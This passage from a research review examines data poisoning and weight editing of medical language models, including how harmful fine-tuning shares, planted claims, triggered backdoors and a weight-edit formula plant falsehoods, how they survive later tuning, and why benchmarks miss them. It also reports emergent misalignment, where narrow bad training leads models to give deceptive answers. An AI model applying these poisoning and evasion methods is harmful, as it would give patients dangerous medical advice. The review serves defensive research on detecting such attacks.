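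Before fine-tuning, the models varied widely in how often they recommended the vaccine, from 8.0% for Llama-2 70B to 100% for GPT-4. Fine-tuning on normal answers brought them all to between 86.6% and 100%, probably because GPT-4 wrote those answers and the other models learned from them to recommend the vaccine. The models seem to have learned from the harmful answers in the same way, and fine-tuning works equally well whether the advice is good or bad.

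The poisoned GPT-4o models also scored about as well as clean ones on standard medical exams, so a buyer who relied on these scores would probably not notice the attack.

### How large a share fine-tuning needs

The table compares models trained on normal answers with models trained on harmful ones. Yang and colleagues also mixed the two in different proportions. The effect grew with the share of harmful answers for every model and every aim. It levelled off at about 75% harmful answers for CT scans and X-rays, but kept growing for vaccines and ultrasounds. The group concludes that poisoning requires a high concentration of harmful examples to reach its full effect on complex medical tasks.

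This seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, including in fine-tuning. But their attacks used triggers, and the clean examples never showed how to respond to the trigger. In the hospital experiment, every normal answer dealt with the same question as the harmful ones and taught the opposite response. With half of the answers harmful, the model would learn contradictory responses to very similar patients.

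The high share is therefore a topic share, meaning a share of the examples on one task, and not necessarily a share of the whole fine-tuning set. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 100,000 questions and answers, of which 500 concern a certain vaccine. An attacker would need 375 examples, or 0.375% of the set, to make 75% of those 500 harmful. It is uncertain whether this would work, because the other 99,500 examples might strengthen the model's accurate medical knowledge in general. But the hospital experiment does not show that an attacker must control most of a company's data.

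The number of harmful answers was also small, at most 1,000 per task, and the large share was easy to reach only because the set was so small. The researchers trained the open models on the examples in four passes, with batches of four, which makes 1,000 weight updates.

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about health, finance, law or programming, in which between 10% and 90% of the answers were correct. In health, the quality of the model's answers rose sharply when the correct share went from 10% to 25%, then began to level off. Ouyang, T and Jin put the threshold for reliably good performance at 50% correct. This agrees with the idea that general quality collapses only when most of the examples are wrong.

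The study is hard to rely on for smaller amounts of incorrect data because its abstract says that 10% to 25% severely harms performance, while its results section calls the effect of the same amount insignificant. A language model graded the answers, and the test had only 100 machine-written questions per field. The errors also varied, so the experiment can't show how many examples an attacker would need to plant one particular piece of bad advice.

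Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who fine-tunes a model and then distributes it, and who can therefore make every example harmful. An outsider who can only slip a few answers into someone else's training set would find it much harder to supply such a large share of the examples. A contractor who writes all the examples on one subject, or a faulty "teacher" model that generates them, falls between these two cases and could fill a whole topic with errors while the rest of the set remained sound.

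### When bad medical advice spreads to other subjects

Fine-tuning a model on harmful medical answers can also make it give harmful or deceptive answers to questions outside medicine. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow set of bad examples has this broader effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the effect in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health and several other fields. Some of the wrong answers were absurd, such as telling people never to see a doctor, while others contained technical detail and only subtle errors. Both kinds made the model broadly misaligned, and the subtle errors did so slightly more often.

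This makes it more plausible that the harm Alber and colleagues saw on medical topics they hadn't attacked was real. The support is indirect because fine-tuning on thousands of bad answers differs greatly from mixing false articles into a pretraining corpus. If subtle errors are at least as damaging as obvious ones, a reviewer who removes only the absurd answers would leave much of the problem.

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) examines what happens when someone finds part of the bad advice before training. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless conversations, after either deleting a quarter of the bad answers or replacing the same quarter with correct answers to the same questions. Replacing them reduced misalignment more than deleting them did. Rewording the bad answers while keeping the advice showed no clear benefit, so the correct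 content seems to have made the difference. This fits the idea that accurate text counteracts false text on the same subject, though misalignment is a different outcome from belief in a particular medical claim.

### An earlier study of breast cancer advice

By March 2024, a group mostly at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona had already tried to poison a clinical model. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes experiments on BioGPT, an open biomedical model based on the design of GPT-2. The group attacked the original BioGPT and a version they had first trained on 65,000 anonymised notes about breast cancer patients. With help from a cancer specialist, they prepared 44 questions about treatment and side effects, then used synonyms to expand these into 1,936 question-and-answer pairs.

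For the data-poisoning attack, the group had GPT-3.5-turbo write fluent answers that included a chosen drug or procedure, then used these answers for instruction tuning. One poisoned model recommended mesna for diarrhoea, where the reference answer was loperamide. The model correctly described how mesna protects the bladder from certain cancer drugs, but falsely added that it also reduces the risk of diarrhoea. Another answer recommended benzodiazepines, which are sedatives, for difficulty urinating.

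The study calls the planted names trigger words, but they appear in the model's answers and don't have to appear in the question, so in this report's terms this is mostly poisoning without a trigger. The group measured success by how often the planted name appeared in the answers, and a chart shows that it appeared much more often in the poisoned models' answers than in the clean models' answers.

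That measure can overstate the harm, because an answer may mention a drug or procedure without recommending it wrongly. One poisoned model wrote that doctors may recommend an excisional biopsy, the planted procedure, if they find cancer in the lymph nodes. A specialist would have to judge whether that answer could harm a patient. The study also had no matched control with accurate answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, so it can't separate the effect of the planted terms from that of the new writing style. The style clearly mattered, since the poisoned models' answers were more predictable than the clean models'. For the version trained on breast cancer notes, the perplexity was 22 for the poisoned model and 39 for the clean one.

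The hospital study by Yang and colleagues is stronger evidence because it used larger models, compared them with controls fine-tuned on clean data, and tested them on real patient notes. The breast cancer study is still useful for its examples of how a poisoned model can combine accurate pharmacology with a wrong recommendation.

### Editing the weights directly

Someone who has a copy of a model can plant a false fact without any training set. Han and colleagues did this with four open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Meditron, a medical version of Llama-2. They altered about 1.1% of a model's weights, all in one layer.

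The method treats part of a layer as a kind of lookup table. A subject such as insulin produces a list of numbers k, the key. A matrix of weights W turns the key into another list, the value v = Wk, which helps determine what the model writes about insulin. The attacker first searches for a value v′ that makes the false statement probable, for example that insulin treats low blood sugar. (It lowers blood sugar, so this advice could kill.) The attacker then replaces W with

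W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C describes how keys are usually distributed. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v′, so the model now retrieves the false value for insulin. For another subject with key q, the change is proportional to (C⁻¹k)ᵀq. If that product is close to zero, the answer about the other subject hardly changes, which is why the edit can be so selective.

Han and colleagues tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical facts and compared the probabilities of the true and false completions before and after each edit. The edits made the false completion much more probable and the true one less probable, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. In one example, GPT-J's output in several contexts presented nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar. GPT-4o had generated the test items, and a doctor who inspected 50 of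 them found 47 fully consistent with the intended false statement.

In another test, the group edited Llama-3 8B with false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing examination. The edited model gave a different answer from the original model in 36.0% of cases, though the changed answers were not necessarily wrong or the ones an attacker would want.

The group also reports that editing the model planted false claims more reliably than fine-tuning did and changed unrelated answers less. They describe the fine-tuning as a data-poisoning attack, but it was very limited: it adjusted a single layer on the false statements and stopped early. The comparison is therefore little guide to what an attacker could achieve by placing thousands of varied documents in a training corpus.

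An attacker who edits a model still has to get other people to use the altered copy, as does the attacker that Yang and colleagues imagine. A hospital can reduce both risks by getting its models from a source it trusts. This does not protect against false articles that a trusted developer collects by accident, because the developer's own copy is already poisoned.

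## Whether later training, prompting or retrieval removes the falsehood

A developer who has unknowingly pretrained a model on false medical text will normally train it further before releasing it. This usually includes instruction tuning and often preference training, which makes answers that people prefer more probable than those they reject. The hospital or company that runs the chatbot may also give it a standing instruction to be careful or have it retrieve information from a medical database. Any of these steps might repair the model, even if nobody knows it is poisoned. Later training nearly eliminated the effect of poisoning in some experiments but left much of it in others.

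### Three attempted repairs of the poisoned medical models

Alber and colleagues tried a cautionary instruction, retrieval and fine-tuning on their own 4-billion-parameter models. The instruction, a sentence placed before each test prompt, was to keep to evidence-based medicine and avoid harmful answers. For retrieval, they searched 23.5 million PubMed abstracts for the one closest in meaning to each test prompt and placed it before the prompt. They tested the instruction and retrieval on the model poisoned at 0.001%.

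The researchers tested fine-tuning on a different model from the one they used for prompting and retrieval. This model was poisoned at 0.1% and had trained on a hundred times as many false tokens. Fine-tuning took ten passes through 16,407 medical questions and answers, or about 2,560 weight updates. None of the three methods significantly lowered the rate of harmful passages.

These models were poorly suited to such a test because they had no instruction tuning. A model trained only to continue documents has not been trained to follow requests, so it treats a cautionary sentence as more text to continue. It has also not been trained to rely on an abstract as evidence.

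Another weakness of the retrieval test was that the search returned only nine different abstracts for all the sentence fragments, and it chose them by similarity of meaning. An abstract about a vaccine's side effects can be similar to a false claim about that vaccine without contradicting it. The fine-tuning set covered medicine broadly, so perhaps few of its answers contradicted the planted claims. The researchers also tested the fine-tuned model with the same sentence fragments, so they could have missed an improvement that appears only when someone asks a full question.

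### How little a small sample can show

The supplement mentions 30 test openings for retrieval but also "20 completions". If reviewers read only one passage per opening, the test had almost no chance of showing that a repair worked.

Suppose the poisoned model wrote harmful text in 7% of passages. Thirty passages would then contain about two harmful ones. A perfect repair would reduce that to zero, but an unrepaired model would also produce no harmful passages in a sample of 30 with probability

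0.93³⁰ ≈ 0.11

This is above the usual 5% threshold, so even a perfect result would not have been statistically significant. With 20 passages, the probability would be 23%.

A significant result was possible but still unlikely if the poisoned model's rate was much higher. For example, if poisoning had raised the rate from 20% to 24.8%, a sample of 30 would have to contain three or fewer harmful passages for the drop to be significant. A model fully restored to the clean rate would produce so few only about 12% of the time.

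The group may have generated several passages from each opening, as its main experiments involved hundreds of passages. But the main result at 0.001% was only just significant. A test with the same number of passages would have had a slightly better than even chance of detecting a repair that removed all the added harm, and about a one in five chance if the repair removed half of it. For an 80% chance of detecting a complete repair, reviewers would have to read about 230 passages from each model if poisoning had raised the rate from 2.2% to 7.0%, and about 930 if it had raised it from 20% to 24.8%.

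The results for the instruction and retrieval are therefore consistent with no benefit, a moderate benefit, and possibly complete removal of the harm. The fine-tuning result may be somewhat more informative, because a model trained on a hundred times as much false text probably had more harm to remove. But the supplement doesn't give the harm rates, so we can't tell how large an improvement that test rules out.

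### Telling an instruction-tuned model that it may be wrong

*Believe It or Not* describes a stronger test of cautionary instructions, using Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model that can follow them. The researchers chose 24 false claims and usually planted one at a time by training the model on 40,000 invented documents supporting the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This instruction only slightly lowered the model's agreement with the planted claims.

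Most of the claims also survived a debate in which another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, pointed out contradictions over four turns. Longer reasoning also had little effect when the researchers planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still concluded with the planted temperature of 450°F.

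Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were more fragile. A false claim about how often a medical side effect occurs is probably more like the plausible claims, because nothing in basic science obviously rules it out.

The experiment's design helped the falsehoods persist. The researchers added them after instruction tuning, so no later training could weaken them, and 40,000 documents about one claim is far more than most attackers could get into a corpus. The results suggest that a general warning won't correct a falsehood that a model has learned thoroughly. They don't show whether a model learns a falsehood that thoroughly when false text makes up a tiny part of its pretraining data.

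### Planted behaviour that outlasted tuning

Zhang and colleagues tested whether poison added during pretraining survived later training. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. At their main poison rate of 0.1%, they planted about 100 million of those tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on poison-free conversations chosen for helpfulness and safety, and used the same collections for preference training.

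| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Poison rates tested | Effect after both stages of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | 0.0001% to 0.1% | Persisted at 0.001% and above |
| Repeating the user's prompt | Yes | 0.1% | Persisted |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | 0.1% | No measurable increase |
| Favouring one side of a comparison | No | 0.1% | Persisted |

The one attack that failed did so because the models never learned to give coherent answers to harmful requests, so safety training had little to remove.

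The biased comparisons are closest to false medical text. Zhang and colleagues planted 50 factual errors, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest, and 50 preferences between products. After both stages of tuning, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did. In the charts, the increases are no more than about 25 percentage points and follow no clear pattern by model size.

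The factual errors are especially relevant to medicine because ordinary web text contradicts them. The effect also appeared in at least some written answers. After tuning, a poisoned model with 7 billion parameters wrote that Texas was slightly smaller than California and invented areas for both.

The group tested poisoning at 0.001% only with an attack that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger, though the paper is often summarised as showing that poisoning in general survives tuning at that rate. They tested false comparisons only at 0.1%, a hundred times the lowest rate in the vaccine experiment.

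### Effects that shrank after tuning

Graf and colleagues tested comparisons at lower doses of poisoned text and found that the effect persisted much less. They used three pairs of names, including Pfizer and Moderna, from Zhang and colleagues' product comparisons. After pretraining, they tuned the models on the safety and chat parts of Olmo 3's instruction data, without preference training.

The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a poisoned model favoured the planted name than a clean model of the same size did at the same stage. The figures are averages over the three pairs, so they don't describe the vaccine makers alone.

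| Parameters | 0.001% poison: before → after tuning | 0.01% poison: before → after tuning | 0.1% poison: before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 |

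At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its original shift and the largest about 14%. At the lowest dose, they kept 60% and 21%. The larger models therefore lost a larger share of their shift, although at the lowest dose the remaining shift was small at every model size and followed no clear trend.

After tuning, all 15 averages were still slightly above those of the clean models, which suggests that some effect remained. But the group used only 20 test questions for each pair of names, and the 709-million-parameter model kept less of the effect at the highest dose than at the lowest, so differences of one or two points in this table are probably noise.

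The planted texts in these runs were labelled as exchanges between a user and an assistant. Graf and colleagues also trained models on questions and answers without such labels, at a poison rate of 0.1%. Before tuning, the unlabelled texts were about as effective as the labelled ones, with shifts of 17 to 20 points at every size. After tuning, the shift was 9.0 points in the smallest model, 7.7 and 2.0 in the next two, 0.1 in the 709-million-parameter model and −0.3 in the largest.

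Part of this drop may come from a change in the test. The researchers questioned each model in the format of its planted text before tuning, and in the chat format it had learned during tuning afterwards. A preference tied to the original format could have stayed in the weights without showing up in a chat. This makes little difference to users, who also ask their questions in a chat.

Whether tuning removes a falsehood or only suppresses it matters because a suppressed falsehood could return. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier evidence that tuning often suppresses unwanted behaviour without removing it. The researchers changed how models behave by changing their pretraining text, tuned the models, and then trained them further on harmless multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. The models mostly kept the behaviour they had after tuning. This is mildly reassuring, but the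 experiment concerned general conduct, and the result might not hold for a specific false claim.

### Why the results disagree

Planted comparisons lasted better in Zhang and colleagues' experiments than in the other group's, and several obvious factors don't explain why. Both groups included the same product pairs, and both compared the probabilities a model assigned to two answers. Zhang and colleagues also added preference training, which could have weakened the planted preferences further.

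They also used less planted text per comparison. If they divided their 100 million tokens evenly among 100 comparisons, each got about a million. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on about 52 million planted tokens for a single comparison at the same poison rate.

The variety of the text is a more promising explanation. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts for each pair of names, in one format at a time. If each text had about 50 tokens, their largest model trained on each one about 26,000 times at the highest dose. Zhang and colleagues planted answers to 4,000 different questions and used the chat formats of five models. If each question and answer also had about 50 tokens, it would have appeared about 500 times. Varied text may teach a model a preference that carries over to a new format, instead of the particular texts it may learn from heavy repetition in one format.

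Other experiments support this idea. In *Believe It or Not*, the variety of the invented documents was an important reason models applied the planted claims in new situations. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a triggered behaviour planted in pretraining survived fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. It generally lasted better when the planted text was varied prose rather than dialogue. The opposite happened to the unlabelled texts of Graf and colleagues, which were few and heavily repeated.

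However, repetition doesn't explain why larger models lost more of the effect. The 65-million-parameter model at the highest dose trained on each text about 1,300 times and kept 40% of its shift. The 1.3-billion-parameter model at the middle dose trained on each text about 2,600 times, a fairly similar number, but kept only 18%.

The two groups also used different instruction data, and one dataset may have changed the models more than the other. Tuning each group's poisoned models on the other group's data would show how much of the disagreement comes from instruction tuning.

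The 2,000 vaccine articles that Alber and colleagues planted resemble the varied text more than the 40 repeated ones. The near-zero result for unlabelled text may therefore underestimate the risk from false medical articles.

### Training aimed at the planted behaviour

Tuning works much better when it directly contradicts what the attacker planted. Souly and colleagues tested this on their 6.9-billion-parameter model, which switched from English to German after a trigger. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English. The attack success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through general instruction tuning.

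After the researchers poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. The examples did not need to include the trigger, but the researchers had to know that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German.

Training that did not target the behaviour weakened it more slowly. Further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the language switch, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, then continued fine-tuning on clean examples. The attack's success rate approached zero only after about 100,000 clean examples. The models and behaviours differed, so these results don't directly measure how much more efficient targeted correction is.

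This could partly explain why 16,407 general medical questions and answers produced no clear improvement in Alber and colleagues' experiment. A developer who knows that a model repeats a false claim about a particular vaccine could write a few hundred accurate answers about it. Without knowing which claim is false, the developer has to rely on general tuning, or on checks that don't change the model, such as comparing its answers with a knowledge graph.

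### What to expect from larger models

Studies differ on whether larger models keep more of what was planted. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept a smaller share of the planted preference after tuning, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the planted behaviour, in models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their attack used a trigger, which clean tuning data doesn't contradict, so their result may not hold for a false claim about a common vaccine.

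All three experiments used smaller models than those behind current chatbots, which also go through much more tuning. It is therefore unsafe to conclude from the trend in Graf and colleagues' table that poisoning disappears in large models, or from the other two experiments that it survives in full.

Smaller effects would still be hard to rule out. If tuning reduced the 4.8-point rise in harmful vaccine passages by the same proportion as it reduced the preference in the 1.3-billion-parameter model at 0.001%, a rise of about one percentage point would remain. This is only an illustration, since the two experiments measured different things. If the clean model's rate was 2.2%, reviewers would have to read about 3,200 passages from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than the hundreds that Alber and colleagues read. With a one-point rise, a chatbot that answered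 a million questions about vaccines would give about 10,000 more harmful answers.

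## Why medical benchmarks and direct questions miss poisoning

A poisoned model can pass medical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a program can mark. Developers usually judge a medical model by its benchmark score because having people read thousands of passages is expensive. A poisoned model can also pass when someone who suspects a particular falsehood asks about it directly.

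### Scores on the usual medical tests

Alber and colleagues gave their poisoned and clean models five medical tests. MedQA has questions from professional exams such as the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA has questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In PubMedQA, a model reads an abstract and answers a research question with yes, no or maybe. The other two were the clinical knowledge and professional medicine parts of MMLU, a broad test of 57 subjects. Language models tend to favour certain answer positions, so the group averaged each model's probabilities over every possible order of the choices. The poisoned models performed comparably to the clean ones on all five tests, according to a passage from the paper quoted by TechSpot.

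This result is weaker evidence than it seems. Models with 1.3 or 4 billion parameters and no instruction tuning probably do little better than guessing on exam questions, so poisoning could not lower their scores much. PubMedQA has another weakness, because a model can find the answer in the abstract supplied with the question even if it has learned something false.

GPT-4o, which Yang and colleagues poisoned through fine-tuning, is a better test case because it answers about 80% of MedQA questions correctly. The table shows its scores after fine-tuning on normal answers and on harmful ones.

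| Aim of the attack | MedQA: clean → poisoned | MedMCQA: clean → poisoned | PubMedQA: clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage vaccination | 81.93% → 78.87% | 73.58% → 69.88% | 64.30% → 62.30% |
| Recommend a dangerous drug pair | 80.83% → 80.20% | 73.06% → 71.72% | 67.70% → 61.20% |
| Order unnecessary scans | 80.20% → 81.46% | 72.36% → 72.70% | 61.60% → 64.30% |

The model poisoned against vaccination lost about 3 points on MedQA, while the share of patients to whom it recommended the vaccine fell by 79 points. The model that ordered unnecessary scans scored slightly higher than the clean version on all three tests.

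### How large a gap has to be

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, so part of any score is luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score, the typical size of this chance variation, as

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For 80% accuracy on the 1,273 questions of MedQA, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,273), or about 1.1 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between two such models is √2 times as large, about 1.6 points. By the usual 95% criterion, a gap stands out from chance when it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error, which here is 3.1 points, or about 40 questions.

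The next table repeats the calculation for all five tests, assuming 80% accuracy on each.

| Test | Questions | Standard error of one score | Gap that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 1.1 points | 3.1 points (40 questions) |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 0.6 points | 1.7 points (72 questions) |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 1.8 points | 5.0 points (25 questions) |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 272 | 2.4 points | 6.7 points (18 questions) |
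| MMLU professional medicine | 265 | 2.5 points | 6.8 points (18 questions) |

A few poisoned topics rarely affect that many questions. MedMCQA covers more than 2,000 healthcare topics, with about two questions per topic on average. Ten attacked topics would account for about 20 questions, so even a model that got all of them wrong would lose well under 72. A realistic loss would be much smaller. The lowest dose of vaccine misinformation produced about five more harmful passages per hundred, and an effect of that size would change about one of those 20 answers.

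By this standard, seven of the nine gaps in GPT-4o's scores could be due to chance. The other two, a loss of 3.7 points on MedMCQA after vaccine poisoning and a loss of 6.5 points on PubMedQA after drug poisoning, are each more than three standard errors wide. So Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the scores are "of the same level" is a little too strong.

Even so, these gaps would do little to help a hospital detect poisoning. The three clean models scored between 61.6% and 67.7% on PubMedQA, so a score of 61.2% wouldn't look suspicious unless the hospital knew which clean model to compare it with. The drop on MedMCQA is more distinctive, and the poisoned model scored below all three clean ones there too, but the drop doesn't show that the problem concerns vaccines.

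Miller explains that comparing two models question by question is more sensitive because it removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. Suppose two models get different results on only 100 MedQA questions. If they were equally likely to be right on each one, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 20 questions, half as many as before. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that also averaging several answers to each question lets controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller. But both methods require a clean version of the same model, which a hospital buying a finished model doesn't have.

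The same pattern appears outside medicine. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes tests of 12 models on three general benchmarks before and after poisoning aimed at particular tasks. Scores changed by 1.0 point on average and by 3.4 points at most. The poisoned model scored slightly higher in 16 of the 36 comparisons.

Measures of fluent writing are no better at finding false claims. Han and colleagues found that perplexity on general text stayed the same after they edited false medical facts into a model's weights. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that clean and poisoned answers scored similarly on word overlap with a reference answer. Replacing one drug's name with another's changes only a word or two, so it barely affects such a score.

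Benchmark scores do fall when the falsehoods cover many subjects. *Unveiling Imitation Learning* (2024) trained 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on instruction data in which the share of corrupted examples ranged from none to all. As the share rose, the MMLU score fell substantially and most other scores also fell steadily. A benchmark can therefore show that a training set was bad overall, but it is a poor way to find one false claim in an otherwise sound training set.

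### The spleen experiment

A tester who sees a lower score may also blame poison for harm that any further training would have done. The spleen experiment that Tian and Rizoiu reported in October 2026 shows how large this effect can be. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 1,800 documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body, and another on 1,800 matching documents that correctly put it on the left. The two sets had the same number of tokens and used "left" and "right" equally often. Both copies also trained on the same 1,200 documents about other subjects.

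On 12 new test items about the spleen's position, the poisoned copy always favoured the false answer and the clean copy always favoured the true one, so the training had worked. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, the original model scored 77.35%, the clean copy 69.56% and the poisoned copy 69.35%. Truthful training therefore lowered the score by about 7.8 points, nearly as much as the 8.0 points lost by the poisoned copy. On the 135 anatomy questions, the original answered 106 correctly, the poisoned copy 85 and the clean copy 84.

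The remaining 0.2 points are a difference of 30 questions. The clean copy correctly answered 232 questions that the poisoned copy missed, and the reverse happened on 202. Comparing the models question by question gives the gap a standard error of about 0.15 points, compared with 0.55 if the scores are treated as separate samples. Even with the smaller standard error, the gap can't be distinguished from zero.

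Only six MMLU questions mention the spleen, and two of them ask where it is. The poisoned copy answered both correctly, even though it had favoured the false location on all 12 test items. A benchmark can therefore miss the change even when it includes a question about the poisoned fact. Perhaps the wording of the exam questions or their answer choices brought out what the model had learned in pretraining.

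Even with a matched control, a difference in scores may not come from the poisoning. Tian and Rizoiu also trained three pairs of models on documents about Spain's capital, and in one pair the poisoned model scored 10.4 points higher on MMLU than the clean one, because that clean model was unusually weak. The order of the answer choices can also change the result. On MMLU's moral scenarios subject, the difference between a poisoned model and its control ranged from −13.3 to +8.4 points across four orders. A tester therefore needs several training runs and several answer orders before attributing a small difference to false text.

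### From answers to decisions

Asking directly about a planted claim avoids the problem of coverage, but a model's answer about a fact may differ from how it uses that fact. Tian and Rizoiu tested for this difference with a capital-city game. The game has eight cities, including a country's true capital and the false capital planted in training.

A program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions. Each names four of the cities and asks whether the capital is among them. Each city has its own pattern of seven answers that would be correct if it were the capital, and any two patterns differ in exactly four places. The program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so a single wrong answer doesn't change the result. The program always uses this rule, and the training text contained nothing about the game, so poisoning can change the choice only by changing the model's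 answers.

Tian and Rizoiu ran this game on the eight models trained on 1,000 false statements per country and on matched controls trained on true statements, with five random seeds for each model. In the direct test, they compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals after openings such as "The capital of France is". The table gives the averages.

| Model | Direct test: planted answer preferred | Game: planted city chosen, clean → poisoned | Game: true capital chosen, clean → poisoned |
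|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
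| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The poisoned models nearly always preferred the planted answer in the direct test, but the rate at which they chose the planted city in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Some of these increases are small compared with the variation between training runs, but all eight models shifted in the same direction, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

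Much of the difference appears before the program picks a city. When a question separated the true capital from the planted one, the smallest poisoned model chose the planted side only 42.4% of the time, compared with about 28% for clean models. The direct test closely resembles the training statements, while a question about a list of cities requires the model to use the fact in an unfamiliar form.

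The game's error correction reduces the effect further. Four of the seven questions separate the two capitals, and apart from ties, the planted city can beat the true one only if at least three of those four answers favour it. If each answer does so independently with probability q, the chance of this is

P = 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴

which gives 21% for q = 0.424 and 7% for q = 0.28. These figures are very close to the 21.3% and 6.9% in the table, although the formula ignores ties and the other six cities. A medical decision may have no such protection. If a prescription depends on a single answer about whether two drugs are safe together, one error is enough.

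Poisoned models also chose the true capital less often in all eight cases, by 3.3 to 26.4 points. In most cases this drop was larger than the rise in planted choices, partly because a mix of answers, some fitting the true capital and some the planted one, can match a third city best. Someone who checks only for the planted answer would miss these errors.

### Correct answers that hide a change

The models sometimes passed the direct test on a fact even though their decisions about it had changed. Tian and Rizoiu trained the two smallest models on 500 false statements per country, for 11 countries in each of three runs. In 15 of these 33 cases, each model still preferred the true capital on the direct test. Those 15 cases included 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model switched from the true capital to the planted one, and 12 of the 18 such games for the larger model. Retraining a clean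 model with a different seed produced only about 3 comparable switches for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger.

The direct test missed the change because it records only which answer scores higher. In the smaller model, the true capital's average lead in log-probability per token fell from 18.4 to 0.15 for the facts that passed and from 16.4 to −0.30 for those that failed. The two groups changed by similar amounts, but one ended just above zero and the other just below.

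The wording of a direct question can also change the result. In separate single runs with 128 false statements per country, Llama-3.1-8B gave the false capital for 6 of 12 countries when asked for a city, but for 11 of 12 when asked for a one-sentence fact. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the false capital for 11 countries when asked for a city, but wrote truthful sentences for all 12. Llama also wrote some falsehoods even though it gave the true answer a higher score, so comparing probabilities would not have caught them.

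A poisoned model may state a falsehood only when it works through intermediate steps. Tian and Rizoiu asked a poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter model for the currency of Chile's capital, and it correctly answered the Chilean peso. When they told it to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then answered the euro. Few questions met the strict conditions for this comparison, so we know that the error can occur but not how often. It would be worth testing for this error in medical models that write out their reasoning before they recommend a treatment.

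### Correct answers after retraining, wrong choices in the game

A developer who discovers a planted falsehood might train the model on true statements and then ask about the fact again. Tian and Rizoiu found one setting in which this check would have been misleading. They took a Qwen2.5-1.5B model trained on text that named false capitals in place of the true ones, then gave it 2,048 weight updates on the correct capitals. Afterwards it preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, depending on the run. In the game, however, it chose the true capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from random choice. A clean model given the same correction chose the true capital 88.4% of the time.

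Correcting the poisoned models caused this failure, because they had chosen the true capital in 81% to 94% of games before the correction. Tian and Rizoiu interpret the result differently, as correction restoring the fact but not the decisions built on it. After the correction, the models rarely chose the planted capitals, which made up only 25 of 825 choices. They had become almost unable to answer the game's questions, saying yes about equally often whether the correct answer was yes or no.

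This failure may be rare, since the severe form comes from one small model and one kind of fact. When the poisoned text also kept the true statements, the corrected model chose the true capital in 82.7% of games, down from 88.8%, and did not differ consistently from clean models. Corrected Llama and Gemma models did badly on decisions whether or not they had been poisoned, so those tests can't show an effect of poisoning.

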